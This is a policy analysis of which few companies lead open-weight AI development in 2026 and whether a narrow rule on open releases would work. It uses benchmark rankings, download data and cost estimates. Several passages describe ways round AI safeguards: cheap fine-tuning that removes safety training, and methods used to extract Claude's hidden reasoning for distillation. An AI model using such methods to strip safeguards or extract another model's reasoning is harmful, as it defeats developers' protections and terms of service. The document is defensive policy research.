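# The few companies behind the strongest open-weight AI models, and what this means for rules on open releases

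## Open-weight models and the case for a narrow rule

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, known as weights, anyone can download and run. Most people use closed models instead, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, whose developers keep the weights on private servers and give customers access through an app or a programming interface. The most capable open-weight models come from a few companies, most of them Chinese. This suggests an argument for a narrow rule. If only a few companies matter, a rule on open releases could bind them and leave thousands of smaller publishers, researchers and hobbyists alone.

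### What weights are, and what a download allows

A large language model turns text into numbers, performs a very long calculation on them and turns the result back into text. The weights are the fixed numbers in that calculation. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, compares them to billions or trillions of dials that an algorithm adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Much of what the model has learned is encoded in them. Running the model also requires a description of its architecture, which specifies how the numbers combine, and inference code, the program that carries out the calculation.

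Training accounts for nearly all the expense of producing and copying a model's weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review of AI risks. Once the weights exist, anyone who has the file can copy it using only bandwidth and disk space.

Running an open-weight model can take expensive hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the model fills 405 gigabytes of memory and needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $200,000. At its original two bytes per weight, it fills 810 gigabytes and needs eleven. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, roughly seven times as many. Almost nobody can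 run a model of that size at home, but anyone with a budget can rent the chips or pay a host (a company that stores weights for download or runs open-weight models for customers). Some small models run on a personal computer, including an 8-billion-weight reduced version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the developer seeing the questions or answers, which helps both hospitals with confidential records and fraudsters. Some research on how models reach their answers also requires the weights, which a programming interface does not provide. Holders of the weights can also train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing than the original training, and can adapt a model to, for example, legal drafting or a language that big companies neglect. Someone who fine-tunes another developer's model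 and then publishes or deploys the result is a modifier.

Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the effects of that training are stored in the weights, and further training can undo them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises experiments in which one team removed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older Meta model, for under $200 of computing, and another reversed a model's behaviour with only about a hundred examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so someone modifying a model may weaken its safeguards by accident.

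### Open weights, open source and access through a service

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a scale of access to models, from fully closed to fully open. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Next come models that people can use only inside one application, then models that a customer's own software can call through an application programming interface (API), then models that customers can also fine-tune through the API while the weights stay with the developer. After those come models with downloadable weights. At the open end, the developer publishes weights, training data and code, with no limits on use.

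The press and the companies often call every downloadable model "open source". But the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a stricter definition for AI. Under its Open Source AI Definition, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without permission, and to study, modify and share it. Developers must therefore provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Very few prominent models qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe. Fully open models, such as Pythia from the research group EleutherAI and OLMo from the institute Ai2, are used mainly for research.

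*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) divides licences into permissive ones, which let people use, change and sell the model freely, and custom ones, which add conditions. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence. Kimi K3 has a custom licence that requires companies selling access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes $20 million. Courts have tested few of these terms. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, doubt that licence terms restrain misuse much, and cite allegations that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it. A revenue clause can bind a cloud company but is hard to enforce against an anonymous user who has a copy of the model.

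The weights matter most to a regulator worried about misuse. A developer that withholds its training data makes its model harder to study and reproduce, but barely limits what users can do with it. A statute covering only "open-source AI" in the strict sense would miss all sixteen releases on Mozilla's list.

### Why the moment of release matters

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025 that illustrate why faults are harder to correct in open-weight models. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. Later that year, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people went on to download more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main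 public library for model weights. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version but could not have replaced the copies already on other people's machines.

A developer can withdraw a closed model even faster than that. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. No developer of an open-weight model could carry out such an order.

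Much of what makes a closed model safer is outside the model. The developer runs filters that block dangerous questions and answers, watches accounts for signs of abuse, bans customers and patches faults for everyone at once. All of this happens on the developer's servers, so none of it is part of the weights that users download from an open release. Some developers publish a filter alongside the weights, but users can leave it off.

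*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open release "one-directional" because a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterwards. A regulator who delays a harmless release does some harm, perhaps a lot, but can end the delay the next day. There is no comparable remedy for allowing a dangerous release. This is a reason to examine models carefully before release, but it does not settle how much delay is justified, since delay burdens every legitimate user.

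Some control also remains after release. Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops casual users even if determined ones find another copy. The largest models need data-centre hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of them to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Regulators can also reach hosts, which have addresses and bank accounts. But at release a regulator loses the one point where one company's decision covers every future copy.

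### From Llama to Kimi

The companies that make that decision for the strongest models have changed quickly. Meta made open-weight language models popular with Llama in February 2023 and was still releasing leading ones, such as Llama 3.1 405B, in mid-2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. Meta's Llama 4 fell short of expectations that spring. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and K3 a year later. By 3 December 2026 its Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

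### The argument in six premises

The open frontier is the capability of the best open-weight model at a given date, and the leading open developers are the companies at or close to it. Other developers publish many weaker models, and by July 2025 Hugging Face held more than 200,000 text-generation models. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded were about 400 times the size of others, and they argue that one rule should not cover them all.

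Tse and colleagues reason in a similar way. They work at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and at Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, and they confine their guidance to a "narrow subset" of open-weight models whose capabilities in dangerous fields approach or match the current frontier. They want to avoid burdening the rest. Their framework is advice to developers about managing risk, however, and a law needs more support than advice does. Spelled out, the case for a narrow law has six premises:

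1. Few developers make the strongest open-weight models.
2. This will last for as long as the rule has to work.
3. A law can define those models and developers without catching others.
4. A government can reach the developers, so that they obey or pay for not obeying.
5. If they held back, other developers would not soon release comparable open-weight models.
6. The cost of the rule is acceptable, given the harm it prevents.

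A government can therefore restrict the open release of the most capable models with a narrow, inexpensive and effective rule.

The premises need different kinds of support. Whether only a few developers lead, whether that will last and whether others would replace them are empirical questions, and the last two require forecasts. The rule's definition and reach are legal questions, but they also have practical sides. A definition is useless if nobody can measure what it refers to, and legal jurisdiction over a foreign company does not ensure that it complies. Whether the rule's drawbacks are acceptable is a value judgment. People who agree on how much research and business would be lost, and which attacks would be prevented, could still weigh these effects differently.

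When one developer holds back a model, another may release a comparable one, which is called substitution. The effect of a rule on open releases therefore depends on how far behind the developers it leaves out are, and the number of leaders does not measure that. Suppose that three companies share the open frontier and ten more are two months behind. A rule that stopped all three from releasing their models would delay open models of that strength by about two months. If fifteen companies shared the frontier and the next was three years behind, a rule would have to cover more companies, but the delay would be far longer.

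Whether the group will stay small is a separate question from whether other companies would replace the leader if it were banned from releasing its models. Without a ban, the group could stay small for years because building the second-best open model isn't worth the money. It could then grow as soon as a ban removed the leader.

A lawmaker can guard against substitution by writing a wider definition that already covers the companies a few months behind. But the wider the definition, the less narrow the rule and the harder its burdens are to accept. The premises about definition, substitution and burdens therefore have to hold for the same version of the rule, and an advocate can't rely on a tight definition for one premise and a broad one for another.

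The argument is also weaker than any one of its six premises looks in isolation, because it depends on all of them. A reader who gave each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give all six together about a 26 percent chance. The premises are not really independent, and most can fail by degrees. For example, a rule that delays dangerous releases by one year instead of the intended three may still be worth having.

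### Four policies the argument could serve

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and advised the government to build the capacity to monitor the models and act later. By 2026 American politicians were discussing several kinds of action, often together. An open letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 others warned against broad restrictions. The proposals fall into four groups, which depend on the six premises to very different degrees.

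**A ban on release** forbids developers to publish the weights of any model above a set threshold. It works only if the government reaches the developer before the upload and sets the threshold in the right place. The public also loses all the benefits of the open version, including research that requires open weights. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

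**Testing before release** lets the developer publish if the model passes, or once the developer has reduced the risk. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but says their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. A useful test has to include attempts to fine-tune the safeguards away, since some users will try to do so. Casper and colleagues also discuss staged release, in which a developer offers partial access for a time and watches for problems before publishing the weights. Testing does less harm than a ban when most models pass, which makes the last premise easier to accept. It requires the same reach over developers as a ban, as well as tests that people can trust.

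**Limits on using foreign models** apply to domestic companies. The proposals that Lawfare describes include liability for companies that host Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table". Part of the motive is retaliation, because some officials accuse Chinese developers of training their models on the outputs of closed American models, a practice called distillation. A government can enforce such limits without any power over a developer in Beijing, which makes the premise about reach much easier to satisfy. But the limits also have less effect, because the weights stay online and criminals can still run them without a licensed host. Such limits therefore address concerns about hidden flaws or data flowing abroad better than concerns about weapons.

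**Limits on inputs** apply before a model exists. The United States has restricted Chinese laboratories' access to advanced AI chips since 2022. The rules bind the sellers of chips, because an American agency can enforce rules against them far more easily than against the buyers. Regulators do not have to define a dangerous model or decide who counts as its developer, but this also makes the controls imprecise. A shortage of chips slows a company's closed models as well as its open ones, and its harmless projects as well as any dangerous one. Chip controls are practicable because few companies make and sell the chips, so the small number of leading open developers matters little here.

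## How few developers there are, by different measures

The first premise, that few developers make the strongest open-weight models, is a claim about concentration, meaning how much of something a few developers account for. Concentration can be measured by top capability, by downloads and use, or by nationality, and each measure gives a different answer. At the start of December 2026, Moonshot AI had the best open-weight model by a clear margin, and ten other developers were less than about five months behind it. Downloads were spread far more widely in the latest large study, and the largest share went to a group that repackages other developers' models. Nine of the eleven developers nearest the open frontier were Chinese, so the field was narrow by nationality.

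### The ranking in late 2026

Many comparisons of open-weight and closed models rely on Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on both. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests, in which office work, coding, science and general abilities each count for a quarter. The tests change often. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions of the index for 2026, and the October version removed four tests and added three, so scores from different versions are not comparable. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 54 in April, but its stronger successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored only 46 on the tests in use at the end of the year.

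The company's other overall score, the Progress Index, avoids this problem by using item response theory, which examiners use to put candidates who took different exams on one scale. The method estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so a model from 2024 and one from 2026 can have comparable scores even if they share few tests.

The table below combines two lists from Artificial Analysis. *Vergleich großer KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (>150B)* ranks open-weight models with more than 150 billion weights on the Progress Index, and *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* ranks open-weight models of all sizes on the Intelligence Index. Each row shows a developer's highest-scoring listed model, and a dash means the list has no score for it.

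| Developer | Country | Model | Weights public | Progress Index | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 337 | 46 |
| Tencent | China | Hy4 | by December 2026 | 326 | 35 |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 323 | – |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash 1017 | October 2026 | 321 | 33 |
| Baidu | China | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | by December 2026 | 321 | – |
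| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | by December 2026 | 318 | 30 |
| Thinking Machines | United States | Inkling 2 Small | by December 2026 | 317 | 31 |
| MiniMax | China | M3.1-Flash | by December 2026 | 317 | – |
| InclusionAI (Ant Group) | China | Ling 3.1 Flash 1019 | October 2026 | 316 | 30 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8 2.4T | by December 2026 | 316 | – |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3-Flash (GLM-5.3 on the Intelligence Index) | by December 2026 | 314 | 32 |
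| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | – | 26 |
| Institute of Foundation Models | United Arab Emirates | K2 Horizon | by December 2026 | – | 18 |
| Reflection | United States | Beam 1.0 | by December 2026 | – | 18 |
| NVIDIA | United States | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | by December 2026 | – | 14 |

The October dates for DeepSeek and InclusionAI come from their version numbers, 1017 and 1019.

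Moonshot leads on both indexes. On the Progress Index, the next ten developers, from Tencent to Z.ai, are within 12 points of one another, and Tencent is about 12 points behind Moonshot. Z.ai's place at the bottom of that group is probably too low, because its score of 314 is for a smaller version of its model. The full-size GLM-5.3 came fourth on the Intelligence Index, ahead of Thinking Machines and Xiaomi. NVIDIA's entry is also one of its smaller models.

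Three companies held or shared the lead in 2026. In February, Lambert's *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) called Z.ai's GLM-5 the leading open-weight model. At the end of April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) ranked Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro joint first, with DeepSeek V4 Pro two points behind. All three had come out within a week of each other. By June, Z.ai led again with GLM-5.2, until Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July.

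*How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker based on the Intelligence Index, had covered 324 open-weight models by June 2026. Only 23 of them, about 7 percent, beat every earlier open-weight model.

### How far the best open-weight models trail closed ones

A ranking gives the order of the developers but not the time between them. Raschka measures that time as each open-weight model's lag at release. The lag is the number of days from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher Progress Index score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

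The closed model that matches Kimi K3.1 Pro is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which reached a score of 337 on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June. Its lag was 175 days at release and 177 days on 3 December. Earlier flagships had lags in the same range: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

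These figures compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case open-weight models are further behind the best that exist.

The research group Epoch AI uses a different composite score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and averages the lag differently. In *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and finds when closed models had reached that level. The average lag was four months, and the average difference in score was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An average over all days will usually exceed the lag at release, because it includes the weeks when the best open-weight model is getting older and has not yet been replaced.

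Open-weight models can trail by longer on specific skills, and different developers can lead. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises tests of cyber capabilities from October 2026, in which open-weight models trailed by six to seven months and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best of them. In a separate experiment that month, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks on six releases at about $1,000 each. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, open-weight models trailed by about seven months. Both sets of results predate the public weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Still, a regulator worried mainly about cyberattacks would have had reason in October to look first at Z.ai, even though Moonshot led the general rankings.

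Researchers also disagree about whether the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into periods and measures how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. For models that reason step by step before answering, this took 8.5 months, from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025. For models that act as agents, Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 after six. The paper concludes that the catch-up time halves with each period. Lambert, writing six months earlier, saw a steady gap of about six months and expected it to stay between six and nine months.

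The two views are more compatible than they sound. Cloutier and colleagues measure how quickly others copy a breakthrough, but the closed companies have usually advanced further by then. Others can therefore match the first model of a period sooner while staying about as far behind the newest closed model.

### Why public and private tests disagree

Open-weight models tend to trail by longer on private tests, whose questions the testers keep secret, than on public ones. The most likely reason is that developers can prepare for a public test by building practice tasks that closely resemble it and training the model on them, which raises the score more than it improves the model's ordinary work. Public test questions may also end up in the training data by accident.

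Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work in their office, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their combination of four agent tests. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to benchmarks being a weak guide to real work. Lambert reports many complaints that Alibaba had tuned its Qwen 3.5 model to benchmarks, and adds that an average over several tests can hide one very poor result.

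Closed developers can prepare for public tests too, so the practice makes the lag look shorter than it is only if open developers do it more, or if closed developers put more of their effort into abilities that public tests miss. Lambert thinks the large American companies have a better sense of which abilities matter. This is plausible because they have more paying customers to learn from, but it is hard to measure.

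Private tests may also be unfair to open-weight models. To keep their questions secret, testers often use an independent host instead of the developer's own service. If the host has set the model up badly, the score falls for reasons unrelated to the weights.

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index mixes public and private tests. For example, its 657 office-automation tasks are private, while its 1,000 difficult knowledge and reasoning questions are public. Neither index therefore measures performance on only public or only private tests.

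The same problem affects the gaps between open developers. If followers tune their models to public tests more than the leader does, fewer developers are close to the leader than the scores suggest. Intelligence Index results are compatible with this. In April the top three open-weight models were within two points of one another, and by the end of the year, on newer tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 points ahead of the next. But a real improvement could also explain the wider lead, because Moonshot had moved to a much larger model in the meantime. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many weights as its predecessors and almost four times as many as GLM-5.2 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

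### How the count depends on the cutoff

Counting the developers near the open frontier requires converting points into time, and Raschka's dates allow a rough conversion. The best closed models rose from 323 points on 9 June to 337 on 1 September, or about five points a month. At that rate, every five points below Moonshot's 337 counts as about one month behind it.

| Distance behind Moonshot | Lowest score included | Developers |
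|---|---|---|
| One month | 332 | 1 (Moonshot) |
| Three months | 322 | 3 (with Tencent and Amazon) |
| Six months | 307 | at least 11 (with DeepSeek, Baidu, Xiaomi, Thinking Machines, MiniMax, InclusionAI, Alibaba and Z.ai) |

Mistral may also belong in the last row, since it has an Intelligence Index score not far below those of Xiaomi and InclusionAI.

The number of developers ranges from one to eleven or more, depending on the time gap allowed, and all of these gaps are short compared with the time it takes to make laws. The middle figure is also sensitive to small differences in score, since DeepSeek and Baidu, with 321 points, miss the three-month group by one point. Closed models improve in jumps, so a single model may have been the first to pass both 321 and 323. If Claude Fable 5 was that model, Raschka's method would put DeepSeek and Baidu level with Amazon, and the three-month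 group would have five members.

A difference of one point is also well within the error of such tests. In the spring, Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6 on its own index, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3, and GLM-5.1 a score of 149.9, with a range of 147.6 to 157.1. The ranges largely overlap, so GLM-5.1 could easily be the stronger model.

The conversion rate matters even more. Closed models improved faster in the autumn, gaining about ten points a month from the beginning of September to 3 December, when Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. At that rate, all eleven developers would be within three months of Moonshot. The slower rate is better for looking back, because closed models passed similar scores in the summer. The faster rate may be better for forecasting how soon the followers could reach 337 points, if they can match the closed companies' recent pace. That forecast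 bears on whether other developers would fill a gap.

A developer can reasonably be called "close to the open frontier" if it is within three months of the leader. That is roughly the time between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so such a developer is about one release behind. By this definition, the leading open developers at the start of December 2026 were Moonshot, Tencent and Amazon. DeepSeek and Baidu were near the three-month limit, and Z.ai may also belong in the group. "A handful" is a fairly accurate description of their number.

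Some security analysts worry about a different group. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai. All seven are in the six-month group above. That group also includes Xiaomi and InclusionAI, which Remler leaves out, although Xiaomi had shared the open lead in April, two months before the report appeared.

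Remler's count is larger mainly because he counts developers whose models reach a fixed level of capability. He argues that governments should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, however far they trail the best American ones. A model that can help run a cyberattack remains dangerous after a better one comes out. A count based on a fixed level of capability grows as slower developers reach that level, while a count based on distance from the leader can stay the same for years. The counts of three leading developers in December and seven capable Chinese developers in June therefore don't contradict each other.

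Lambert calls competition at the open frontier "brutal" and says that many more companies make strong open-weight models than strong closed ones, for which he sees four substantial providers. By his account, the open field is neither small nor concentrated, and top capability is more concentrated among closed developers. The argument for a narrow rule does not depend on that comparison, since a rule could bind eleven companies. But a small number of leaders is not unique to open-weight models.

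### Downloads and use

A developer can lead on capability and still have few users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of downloads, uses Hugging Face's weekly download records from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download of a model per user per day and leaves out models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 models have 2.2 billion downloads in total. They are fewer than half of the models on the site but account for 97.6 percent of all downloads.

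Raw download counts are misleading because automated software repeatedly downloads some old models without anyone using them. For example, one widely used program for running models downloads a small Meta model whenever its developers test their code. For most of their results, Longpre and colleagues therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old.

They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard tool of competition economics. It is the sum of the squares of all the market shares:

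HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is the sum of the squared shares, so large shares count for much more than small ones. If four developers each have 25 percent of downloads, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one has 70 percent and the other three have 10 percent each, it is 0.70² + 3 × 0.10² = 0.52. It ranges from nearly 0, for a market with very many small developers, to 1 for a monopoly. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized developers that would produce the same value, which is four in the first case and about two in the second.

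Before late 2022, downloads were highly concentrated. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40 and 60 percent of them, and in 2021 the indexes for developers and for countries were between roughly 0.3 and 0.6. The release of the image generator Stable Diffusion changed this, because thousands of hobbyists adapted it to particular artistic styles and published the results. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top twenty rose from about 20 percent to more than 50 percent.

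In 2025 concentration began to rise again, mainly because of two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, which together had 14 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025. But the largest single share was only 16.4 percent, held by lmstudio-community, followed by DeepSeek with 9.6 percent. The Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares, was about 0.05, as it would be if some twenty developers had equal shares. The ten largest developers account for 0.046 of that, and all the others could add at most 0.01.

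That figure makes the field look more open than it is, because lmstudio-community converts other developers' models into formats that run more easily on ordinary computers, rather than training its own. Longpre and colleagues found that three such groups accounted for over 22 percent of recent downloads. In some analyses, they credited these downloads to the original model's developer, which gives a better idea of who the public depends on.

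Repackaging also helps explain how downloads can spread across more publishers while the strongest models still come from a few companies. If a thousand modifiers each publish a version of one strong model, the download records will show a thousand more publishers, though none of them could have trained the original. If the original developer stopped releasing models, the modifiers would have nothing newer from it to adapt.

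Most downloads are of models that have little in common with the strongest ones. Half of all downloads in 2025 were of models with fewer than 406 million weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 7,000 times that size. The average was much higher, at 20.8 billion weights, because a few models are very large. About a fifth of downloads in 2025 were of models that generate text. Many of the others classify text, recognise images or turn speech into writing. A company could supply half of the downloads of these other models without making anything that a rule on dangerous capabilities would cover.

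Very large models may even have fewer downloads than small models that are used less. A student who tries a small model on a laptop counts as one download, and so does a cloud company that downloads Kimi and runs it for thousands of customers. Longpre and colleagues say their data are better suited to showing broad trends than to measuring concentration exactly.

Records of actual use avoid part of this problem. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many models. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models most used on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. Many customers evidently do not need the best open-weight model. On 3 August DeepSeek overtook Google as the developer receiving the most requests, although Moonshot had already released the more capable Kimi K3. Price is one likely reason. In July, Artificial Analysis put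 the cost of an average test task at $0.94 with Kimi K3 and $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but rejected them because the service has a limited range of users and models, and it attracts traffic for models that customers cannot easily get elsewhere. Most companies that use OpenAI or Anthropic models do not need an intermediary, so OpenRouter's rankings probably overstate how popular open-weight models are overall. The rankings are more useful for comparing open developers with one another.

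Lambert concludes from several sources that adoption of open-weight language models is "brutally concentrated" because so many good ones exist that most never get tried. Longpre and colleagues find that downloads on Hugging Face are scattered, but they count every kind of model and everyone who uploads one, whereas Lambert is writing about companies that train general language models. Among these companies, a few seem to get most of the use, and they do not always have the best scores.

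### Nationality

Of the eleven developers within six months of the open frontier, nine are Chinese and two, Amazon and Thinking Machines, are American. If each developer counts once, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is (9/11)² + (2/11)², or about 0.70, for countries and only 0.09 for developers, so top capability is much more concentrated by country than by company.

The American share depends heavily on the date. In May the best American open-weight model came from NVIDIA. Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra launch announced* (2026) gave it 48 points on the index as it then stood. The next American model, a small one from Google, had 39, while Moonshot and Xiaomi had reached 54 in April. Amazon's Ergo took the American lead only on 1 December. By Raschka's measure it was 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, just inside the three-month group. Before Ergo, no American developer would have been in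 that group.

The most capable model from outside the two countries was Large 4, made by the French company Mistral, according to Artificial Analysis. It scored 26 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 46 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

In the year to August 2025, models from Chinese organisations accounted for 17.1 percent of Hugging Face downloads and those from American organisations for 15.8 percent, the first time China had been ahead. But 33.8 percent of downloads were of models from individual users without an organisation, and another 23.8 percent were of models from international or online groups. Longpre and colleagues assigned no country to these two categories, which together made up more than half of all downloads.

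## Why so few companies release the strongest models, and whether this will last

A developer reaches the open frontier only if it can train a model close to the best and then chooses to publish the weights. Most developers can't train such a model. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) reports that Chinese organisations had registered 820 large language models with the country's internet regulator by early 2026. But only nine Chinese developers were within six months of the open frontier that December. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can train such models but choose not to publish the weights of their best ones.

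A company needs years and a great deal of money to learn to train a leading model, but it can change its policy on releasing weights as soon as its next model.

### What a strong open-weight model costs

Published training costs differ enormously because they cover different parts of the work. In September 2025 DeepSeek disclosed that training R1 had cost $294,000 on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. Kotasthane and colleagues compare this with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American companies reportedly spend. But the $294,000 covered only the last stage, in which DeepSeek taught an existing model, DeepSeek-V3, to reason step by step. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 estimated that training that model cost about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 an hour. At the same rate, the R1 stage took about 147,000 chip-hours, or about twelve days on 512 chips. Both figures are based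 on renting the chips and leave out salaries and earlier experiments.

Leading models have since become far more expensive. Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate of around 200 million, presumably dollars, for a frontier open-weight model in 2026, more than thirty times the figure for V3 and R1 together. One reason is that they are larger. V3 has 671 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, which Willison (2026) tried in July, has 2.4 trillion.

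Cost does not rise in proportion to size, because many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts. The network has many parts, and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time, so it needs much less computing than a conventional model of the same size. The design does not save memory, because the developer has to keep all the weights loaded. At one byte per weight, just storing the weights of one copy of Kimi K3 fills the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips.

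Serving a mass-market AI product takes even more chips than training it, and Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that it takes ten to a hundred times as many. A developer can train a model on a fixed number of chips over weeks or months, but needs more chips to serve it as the product gains customers.

Companies rarely publish what they spend on staff and data. Open developers save on research by studying one another's releases instead of repeating the work. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, estimates that Chinese companies spend less than a tenth of what the top American ones spend on training, and that they are six to nine months behind. Provincial governments in China also hand out vouchers that cover 20 to 50 percent of the cloud computing costs of training.

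Universities and most start-ups can't afford a bill of 200 million, but Tencent, Xiaomi, Amazon and dozens of similarly wealthy companies can. Money therefore explains why the group is small, but not why it has these particular members.

### How distillation lowers the cost of following

A developer that trails the best closed model can use that model as a teacher. The process has four steps:

1. The developer writes or collects a large number of prompts, such as programming problems.
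2. It sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers, along with the reasoning behind them if it can get it.
3. It throws out the bad examples, often using the stronger model as the judge, and turns the rest into training data.
4. It trains its own model to produce similar reasoning and answers.

A teacher model saves money in the second step. Without one, a developer has its model attempt a hard problem many times and rewards the attempts that succeed, so it pays for the failures too. It can hire experts to write out solutions, but they are slow and expensive. A teacher model supplies a good solution for the price of one answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls training on a teacher's answers a legitimate and widely used method, which companies apply to their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over using a competitor's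 model in violation of its terms of service.

Closed companies try to hide the reasoning because it is the most useful part. Claude, for example, returns a coded reference instead of the reasoning text. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how Chinese developers got around this. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request, making Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the coded references and had Claude turn them back into full reasoning in new sessions.

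Anthropic first accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June 2026. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports Anthropic's claim that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day. In September Anthropic put the total for May to July at over 151 million, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, and said that Alibaba had used the results to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The periods overlap, so the two totals can't be added together.

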